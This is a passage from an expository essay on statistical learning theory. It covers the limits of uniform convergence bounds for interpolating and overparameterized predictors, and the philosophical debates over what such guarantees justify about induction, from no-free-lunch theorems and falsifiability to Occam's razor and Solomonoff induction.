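This is ordinary least squares on the signal coordinates with penalty λ‖v‖². The junk weights have almost no effect on new inputs, so the risk approaches σ² as m grows, provided λ grows more slowly than m.

The tightest two-sided bound also fails for this learner. Negating the junk coordinates gives an equally probable sample, on which each correction has the wrong sign. The error on each example is then twice the residual, so the empirical risk is about 4σ² while the risk is about σ². The bound must therefore be at least about 3σ², although the true gap between the risk and the training error of 0 is only about σ². The same holds for many other interpolating rules, including the one that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

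Two-sided convergence over a norm ball does even worse. Zhou and colleagues proved that in the smallest ball containing the learned predictor, the expected largest absolute gap grows without limit. They expected the one-sided gap to do the same, and Ebtekar and colleagues proved this in 2026 for any problem with at least one signal coordinate.

The proof combines a signal direction with a junk direction that partly cancels it on the sample. Suppose m = 10,000, λ = 100, σ² = 1 and, for simplicity, the true weights are all zero. The learned predictor then has a squared length of about σ²m/λ = 100. Let s be the value of one signal coordinate. Some junk direction has a value of about −0.1s on every training example, where 0.1 is √(λ/m), but almost 0 on new inputs.

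The vector of length 10 that weights the two directions equally predicts about 7.07s on new inputs but only 6.36s on the training inputs. Its risk is therefore about 51 and its empirical risk about 41.5, a gap of 9.5. With a million examples, the ball is larger and the corresponding gap is nearly 100.

Ebtekar and colleagues remark in the same paper that no one-sided version of the 2019 argument is possible. The two statements are compatible because they concern different classes. The 2019 argument uses only the algorithm's typical outputs, which all have low risk when the algorithm succeeds. The norm ball also contains predictors with a risk of 51, which the algorithm does not return.

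### Restricting the class to interpolators

The bad predictor in the ball has an empirical risk of 41.5, which is far from a perfect fit. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider only the vectors in the ball that fit the sample exactly. This class depends on the sample, as does the set of perfect fits in the standard proof for the realizable case. But here the labels are noisy, and a perfect fit no longer indicates low risk.

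They proved that if the ball's radius is α times the length of the shortest interpolator, the highest risk among the interpolators in the ball approaches α²σ². An interpolator 10% longer than the shortest one therefore has a risk of at most about 1.21σ².

We can see why from the numbers above. We can change the predictor and still fit the sample by adding a signal weight t and cancelling its effect on the sample with junk weights. The junk weights need a squared length of about t²m/λ = 100t², and the signal weight adds t², for a total of about 101t². Increasing the ball's radius from 10 to 11 leaves a squared length of 121 − 100 = 21 for this change, so t² can be about 0.21. The risk then rises by t², from 1 to about 1.21.

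A low norm and a perfect fit are enough together, but neither is enough alone. The constant in such a bound also has to be exactly right, because a bound twice as large would give 2σ² for the shortest interpolator and would not show that it is nearly optimal. An earlier general result had a factor of 200,000 ln³ m. Mikhail Belkin said in a 2019 talk that there were no uniform bounds tight enough for this purpose "and no reason they should exist".

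Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with any normally distributed inputs. With high probability, every interpolator of length at most B has a risk of at most about

B² E‖x‖² / m

as long as B is at least the length of the true weight vector. With one signal coordinate, the example gives 100 × 101/10,000 = 1.01.

More generally, for the interpolators in any compact set of weight vectors, the leading term of the bound is W²/m, where W is the average, over random inputs x, of the largest |w·x| for any w in the set. Koehler and colleagues applied this to sets defined by a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This gave what they believe are the first proofs that, in some settings, the interpolator with the smallest such sum is nearly optimal.

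The bound for Euclidean length also recovers a 2020 theorem of Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler on when overfitting is harmless. Roughly, the theorem requires that the inputs have far fewer than m directions of large variance. The remaining variance must be spread over far more than m directions, and its total must be small relative to m.

These results concern large samples. The stated constant in the correction factor can be as high as 66, and with one signal direction and 95% confidence, reducing the correction to 10% takes about 3.2 million examples. The proof also assumes normally distributed inputs, although Koehler and colleagues know of no reason why the bound should fail for other distributions.

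### Bounds that depend only on the model

The bound above uses the training error and the typical size of the inputs. Bartlett and Long studied bounds on the excess risk that do without such information and depend only on the learned predictor, the sample size and δ. They required each bound to hold for all distributions with sufficiently light tails, and to grow by at most a constant factor when the sample size at most doubles. They proved that for the shortest interpolator, every such bound is sometimes very loose. There are well-behaved distributions for which the excess risk is at most of order 1/√m with high probability, while for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time. This result applies whether or not the bound comes from uniform convergence.

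The proof compares two situations that lead to the same predictors. In one, the inputs come from a finite list. If the sample is as long as the list, about 37% of the listed inputs appear in the sample exactly once. On these, the predictor repeats a single noisy label, so its expected squared error on a new label is 2σ² instead of σ². The excess risk is therefore at least about 0.37σ².

When an input appears several times, the shortest interpolator can only fit the average of its labels. The predictor therefore depends only on the distinct inputs and their average labels. A continuous distribution can produce exactly the same kind of list without any repetition, and there the overfitting is harmless because a new input never matches an old one. A bound that looks only at the predictor has about the same value in both cases, so it must be large in both. (The sample sizes differ by a constant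 factor because of the repetitions, which is why the theorem limits how fast the bound may grow.)

The training error would distinguish the two cases. No predictor can fit two different labels for the same input, so the training error is about 0.37σ² in the finite case and 0 in the continuous one. Koehler and colleagues' bound applies only to predictors with zero training error, which they give as the main reason it does not contradict the theorem. The bound also assumes normally distributed inputs, which rules out finite lists of inputs.

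### Surrogate predictors

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep two-sided uniform convergence but apply it to a different predictor. For any surrogate Q, the generalization gap of the learned predictor ĥ is the sum of three differences:

[L_D(ĥ) − L_D(Q)] + [L_D(Q) − L_S(Q)] + [L_S(Q) − L_S(ĥ)]

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term, the gap between Q's risk and its training error. In the linear classifier with memorized noise, we can obtain Q by setting the noise weights to zero. Q makes no mistakes, and since it has only a few weights, uniform convergence holds for its class. The full classifier's risk is about 0.004 percentage points higher, but we know this from a direct calculation with normal distributions. Nagarajan and Kolter object that a bound for Q does not fully explain why the original classifier does well.

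Negrea and colleagues' surrogate for the shortest interpolator in regression is the predictor that the same rule would return if the labels had no noise. Under the conditions of the 2020 theorem, uniform convergence holds for these surrogates. The last of the three differences approaches σ² rather than zero, and σ² is the gap to be explained.

They also give a general method for constructing a surrogate, which is to discard part of the training data. Suppose the inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and the learner labels everything correctly except the exact complements of its training inputs. Complementing all the training inputs gives an equally probable sample on which the learner is always wrong, so two-sided convergence fails. The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. Its average risk is the same as the learner's,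 but it seldom mislabels the exact complement of a training input. With 1,000 examples and k = 20, their bound on the learner's expected gap is about 1.4%.

The decomposition is useful only for some choices of surrogate. If Q does not depend on the sample, its class has a single member and uniform convergence is trivial, but the decomposition then only restates the gap we wanted to bound.

### From constructed problems to deep networks

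Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that a deep network's weights, like those of their linear classifier, are the sum of a simple part and a noisy part. On this view, training finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale, which makes the network accurate, but also creates tiny fluctuations around the training points, which make uniform convergence fail. Bounds for compressed or randomized networks might then succeed because compression and randomness suppress the noisy part.

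Nobody has proved that uniform convergence fails for networks trained on real images. The existing proofs depend on changing the sample in a way that preserves its distribution but makes the network misclassify it. Negating Gaussian noise or exchanging two spheres does this, but there is no obvious equivalent for photographs. On MNIST, some norm bounds grew with the sample size, which shows that those bounds are poor but doesn't prove that every uniform convergence bound must be.

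Bachmann and colleagues used the two spheres to test the idea that a predictor has a simple part and a noisy part. They split an infinitely wide network's predictor into the eigenfunctions of its kernel and kept only the best set. When the output bias was too small, the moved points were still misclassified, so this split did not isolate the noisy part, though another might.

For spheres that are further apart, Nagarajan and Kolter argue informally that the boundary may still have fluctuations too small to reach the moved points, and that two new spheres could be placed within those fluctuations. A bound that also had to hold for the new spheres would fail. This claim is weaker than Theorem 3.1, which applies even when the bound is tailored to a single known distribution. They also leave open whether uniform convergence can explain networks trained with explicit regularization, such as a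 penalty on large weights.

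## What these guarantees justify about induction

David Hume argued that observed cases never logically imply anything about unobserved ones. Defending induction by its past success is circular, because that defense is itself inductive. Uniform convergence looks like at least a partial answer, since it connects errors on a sample with errors on new cases and assumes very little about the distribution D. How good the answer is depends on what else the argument assumes.

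### From a good fit to a low risk

Suppose a learner chooses one of a million rules for medium build using a sample of 3,823 men. The argument for trusting the chosen rule has three premises:

1. The men in the sample and the men the learner will later classify are independent draws from one distribution.
2. The learner fixed the class of a million rules before seeing the sample.
3. The chosen rule gets 2% of the sample wrong.

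The conclusion is that the rule gets at most 7% of new men wrong.

The finite-class bound and the first two premises together imply that, before the sample is drawn, the probability is at least 99% that every rule's sample error will be within five percentage points of its risk. Adding the third premise does not make it 99% probable that this particular rule has a risk of at most 7%.

Suppose a researcher works on 1,000 problems, each with 27 examples and a million rules. In one problem, one of the rules is perfect. In the other 999, the labels are coin flips and the rules err independently, so every rule has a risk of one half, and the chance that some rule fits all 27 examples is about 0.7% per problem. The researcher can therefore expect to find a perfect fit in about eight problems, and in about seven of them the fit is worthless. The guarantee still holds, because it only limits how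 often a sample is misleading, and fewer than 1% of these samples are. With 40 examples per problem, the expected number of problems with a worthless fit falls below 0.001. But how many examples are enough depends on how rare good rules are, which the theory does not specify.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes two ways to get from the guarantee to a conclusion about the learned rule. The first, following Ronald Fisher, is to reason that either the rule's risk is close to its training error or something very improbable has happened, and to dismiss the second possibility. The other, following Jerzy Neyman, is to adopt a policy of always drawing the conclusion, because the policy will rarely be wrong in the long run. In the example, a policy of trusting every perfect fit is wrong in only seven of 1,000 problems, but it is applied in only eight,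 including those seven. Sterkenburg accepts that such guarantees justify a method but warns that they are easy to misread.

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni's 2007 book *Reliable Reasoning* also treats the problem of induction as a question about which inductive methods are reliable, and it presents statistical learning theory as a contribution to that problem. This fits the mathematics, since the guarantee concerns what a procedure does across possible samples. The guarantee is less than Hume's sceptic asked for, because the procedure is reliable only if the premises hold.

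The first premise requires the same distribution to generate past and future data, so it already assumes that the future resembles the past in one respect. The sample can't establish this. If the learner collects data in one town and uses the rule in another, the bound doesn't apply to the second town. The philosopher Kevin Kelly adds that people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the distribution they learned from.

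Even when all the premises hold, the conclusion is only about an average. A rule with a risk of 7% may be wrong about every man in a group that makes up 7% of the population. A low risk also doesn't show that the rule is true, or that it describes how the tailor decides.

### Small classes that disagree

The second premise requires a small class, and there are many of these. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around at 19, so 18 + 1 = 0. An unknown function f maps each of these numbers to a number in the same range. The learner observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0).

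About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly one nineteenth of them. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which predicts 0. But this function fits too:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

It predicts 9, and it disagrees with f₁ on 16 of the 19 inputs.

Both f₁ and f₂ belong to small classes, so class size is not a reason to prefer f₁. The function f₁ belongs to the class of functions ax + b, which has 19 × 19 = 361 members, whereas the class of all cubic polynomials has 130,321. The function f₂ belongs to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361 members. Each small class contains exactly one function that fits the data, and a bound based on the number of hypotheses is the same for both.

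The second class looks like cheating because its leading terms come from a function built to fit the data. If the learner wrote the class down after seeing the sample, the second premise fails. For the same reason, a learner can't obtain a guarantee by finding a perfect fit and declaring it the only member of the class. But if the learner had happened to write down the same class before seeing the sample, the premise would hold and the guarantee would be just as strong.

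The learner can usually tell from a poor fit that a class is bad. If f₁ is the true function, the contrived class can fit three different inputs perfectly only if they add up to 4 modulo 19. The observed inputs do, since 4 + 8 + 11 = 23, but only one in nineteen sets of three inputs does. If f₂ is true, the linear class fails just as often. However, a poor fit does not show which class to try next. Choosing a class of low degree is not a safe general rule, because no linear function matches more than 10 values of the function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest.

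### Why the complexity measures can't choose

The contrived class is the linear class with x³ − 4x² added to every member. Adding a fixed function f to every member of a class does not change its Rademacher complexity, because it adds the same term, (1/m) Σ σ_i f(x_i), to every hypothesis's match with the random signs, and that term averages to zero.

For linear predictors, the bound BR/√m depends on the radius of the set of weight vectors, not on where the set is centred. A ball of radius 1 around a vector of length 1,000 has the same complexity as a ball of radius 1 around zero, so the bound gives no reason to prefer short weight vectors.

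The VC dimension is similarly unchanged if we fix any rule f and reverse every hypothesis's answer wherever f answers yes. Labelings of a set of points that differed before the reversal still differ after it, so the new class shatters exactly the same sets as the old one.

Suppose, for example, that f answers yes when the third decimal of a man's weight in pounds is odd. If we reverse each medium-build rectangle's answers for these men, the resulting class of scrambled rules still has VC dimension 4. The general bound gives the same guarantee for a rule from either class that perfectly fits a sample of 880 men. But if the true concept is a rectangle and the third decimal is effectively random, every scrambled rule misclassifies about half of all men.

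Ebtekar and colleagues show that the dimensions for many labels have the same invariance. PAC-Bayes bounds don't single out a natural class either, because applying the same invertible transformation to the prior and the posterior leaves the divergence between them unchanged. Stability only concerns how much a rule's output changes when the sample changes. These quantities all help control the gap between training error and risk, but none of them determines which class will have a low training error.

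### What no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Counting the functions on 19 points gives a simple no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert, who proved influential theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, learning theory would seem to have nothing to justify.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) examines this conclusion with the example of someone who predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, so its average accuracy over the histories is one half.

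Wolpert's average gives all histories equal weight, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under this assumption, however many mornings the oatmeal has been tasty, the chance that it will be tasty tomorrow is still one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert must justify this assumption, and that his critics need not defend a different distribution over possible worlds.

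They keep the weaker claim that every fixed rule for turning data into predictions fails in some situation where another rule succeeds. This claim needs no such average. The proof that a class of infinite VC dimension cannot be learned gives one version of it.

The weaker claim applies to rules that take only data as input. ERM also takes a hypothesis class, and its guarantee compares its output with the best member of whichever class the user supplies. Relative to the same small class, minimizing training error is provably better than maximizing it, even though ERM with any particular class fails in some situations.

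The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that the theory gives no guidance on how to choose the hypothesis class. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, accepts the point but denies that it is fatal. Following a pragmatist tradition in philosophy, Sterkenburg holds that inquiry always starts from beliefs that nobody currently doubts, and that the useful question is how to improve them. Someone who knows a little about tailoring has reason to prefer ordinary rectangles to scrambled ones. The guarantee does not supply this knowledge, but it shows how to use it.

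### Falsifiability

A class's smallness may be a scientific virtue even if a small class need not be a good one. Karl Popper held that good theories are risky because they rule out many possible observations. Popper's dimension of a theory is, roughly, the largest number d such that no d observations can refute it. A class of low VC dimension also rules out many patterns of labels.

Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, compare Popper's dimension with the VC dimension and find that they differ despite their apparent similarity. One difference is that Popper's dimension depends on the sets of observations that can most easily refute a theory, while the VC dimension depends on the sets that can least easily do so. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, but their Popper dimension is 2 because three points on a line are enough to refute them if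 only the middle point has a different label.

The gap between a class's VC dimension and the smallest number of observations that can refute it can be infinite. For example, the class of rules that answer yes when sin(tx) > 0, with one rule for each value of t, has infinite VC dimension. Four observations can still refute it, because no value of t gives the answers yes, yes, no, yes at the points 1, 2, 3 and 4.

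Seldin and Schölkopf, in *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*, suggest that falsification is active, while statistical learning theory mostly concerns learners who passively receive examples. The sine rules fit this explanation. An experimenter who can choose the inputs 1 to 4 may refute them at once. If the inputs are random draws from a continuous distribution, with probability one some value of t fits any finite set of labels, so a passive learner never refutes the class. Corfield and colleagues therefore leave open whether Popper was a precursor of the theory or described a different kind of learning.

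### Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations. In 1987 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth argued for it mathematically, using the same counting as the description-length bounds. There are few short descriptions, so a rule with a short description is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck.

Daniel Herrmann disputes this reading in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). Herrmann proves a similar theorem that, read the same way, would support an "Anti-Occam's Razor" favouring complex hypotheses. As Sterkenburg explains, the theorem relies on choosing a small set of hypotheses with long descriptions.

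*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* gives an easy way to prove a bound for long programs. All programs are numbered, and a learner with n examples considers only those whose number is a prime up to n. For 100 examples there are 25 such programs, and the chance that any of them has a risk of at least 10% yet fits the whole sample is at most 25 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 0.07%. As n grows, most programs in the set become very long, but the bound keeps improving. A random set of the same size would give the same bound.

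Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann omits parts of the definition of an Occam algorithm which rule out "Anti-Occam" algorithms. But they defend Occam algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, not as an epistemic justification of Occam's razor. Their reply therefore does not restore the claim that a short hypothesis is more likely to be accurate because it is short.

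Sterkenburg defends a different version of the razor, which applies to classes of hypotheses instead of individual hypotheses. The argument has two premises: one should aim to have the guarantees of uniform convergence, and having them requires keeping the class simple, in the sense of a low VC dimension. It follows that one should aim to keep the class simple. This means–ends argument doesn't assume that the world is simple.

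The second premise has limits, as Sterkenburg acknowledges. Following the argument to its extreme would mean choosing a class with one member, which leaves nothing to learn. The learner's knowledge of the problem is usually a reason to choose a larger class, which is more likely to contain a good hypothesis. When that knowledge is weak, as it often is in deep learning, there may be no class that is both plausible and small enough for a useful bound.

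Structural risk minimization relaxes this conflict by using the data to determine how far to go along a sequence of classes, but the learner still has to choose the sequence. The scrambled rectangles have the same VC dimension as the ordinary ones, so the means–ends argument gives no reason to prefer one class over the other.

### A universal prior

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience cannot by itself show which classes work, because learning which classes to use is itself a learning problem, with its own no-free-lunch theorem. After any number of solved problems, every function remains possible for the next one.

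The same reasoning applies to evolution. Suppose each creature in a vast population computes some function on the 19 numbers and survives a day only if its answer to that day's input matches f₁. After three days, all survivors are right about 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in nineteen gets a new input right on the fourth day. So selection leads to generalization only if the population was biased from the start.

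The proposed bias is Solomonoff induction, which mixes the predictions of all computer programs and gives a program of b bits a weight of about 2⁻ᵇ. The mixture therefore assigns any sequence of data at least about 2⁻ᵇ times the probability that the program does. If loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the data, the mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by at most about b bits, however long the sequence. The bound doesn't require the data to be drawn independently, or from any distribution at all.

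The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Ebtekar and colleagues give the mixture access to all the information its user already has. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data, and that no short program can reliably create such information. This justifies the bias by which predictors we can access, without assuming that nature is simple. They call this the "only known answer" to where the bias comes from.

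One objection is that the choice of language brings the original problem back. Sterkenburg points out that any hypothesis that is simple in one language is complex in another. The contrived function f₂ is simpler than f₁ in a language that has a one-symbol name for f₂. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that even universal priors can distribute probability arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length. They respond that a language is suitable if it is already accessible to the user, and that people can agree on a common reference computer that keeps the constants small. This explains why we would choose f₁, but it does not assure us that f₁ is right. They accept that the mixture may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better.

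Like the guarantee for ERM, that claim is relative to a set of competitors, though a far larger one. Someone who shares Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view can therefore accept the theorem without accepting that every learner needs a universal prior. For example, a tailor's assistant who already has good reason to use rectangles doesn't need to compare them with every program.

Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable. Any computable substitute can do arbitrarily badly against a competitor that predicts the opposite at every step and takes about as long to run. Ebtekar and colleagues present the mixture as an ideal for unlimited computation and leave the trade-off between computing time and data for later work.

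The theorem also covers only logarithmic loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving probabilities. The guarantee fails for classification, which counts mistakes. An argument by Hilary Putnam gives a binary sequence on which the mixture's best guess is wrong every time, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, since constructing it requires the incomputable mixture itself. They suggest that a weaker bound may hold for other losses but have not proved one.
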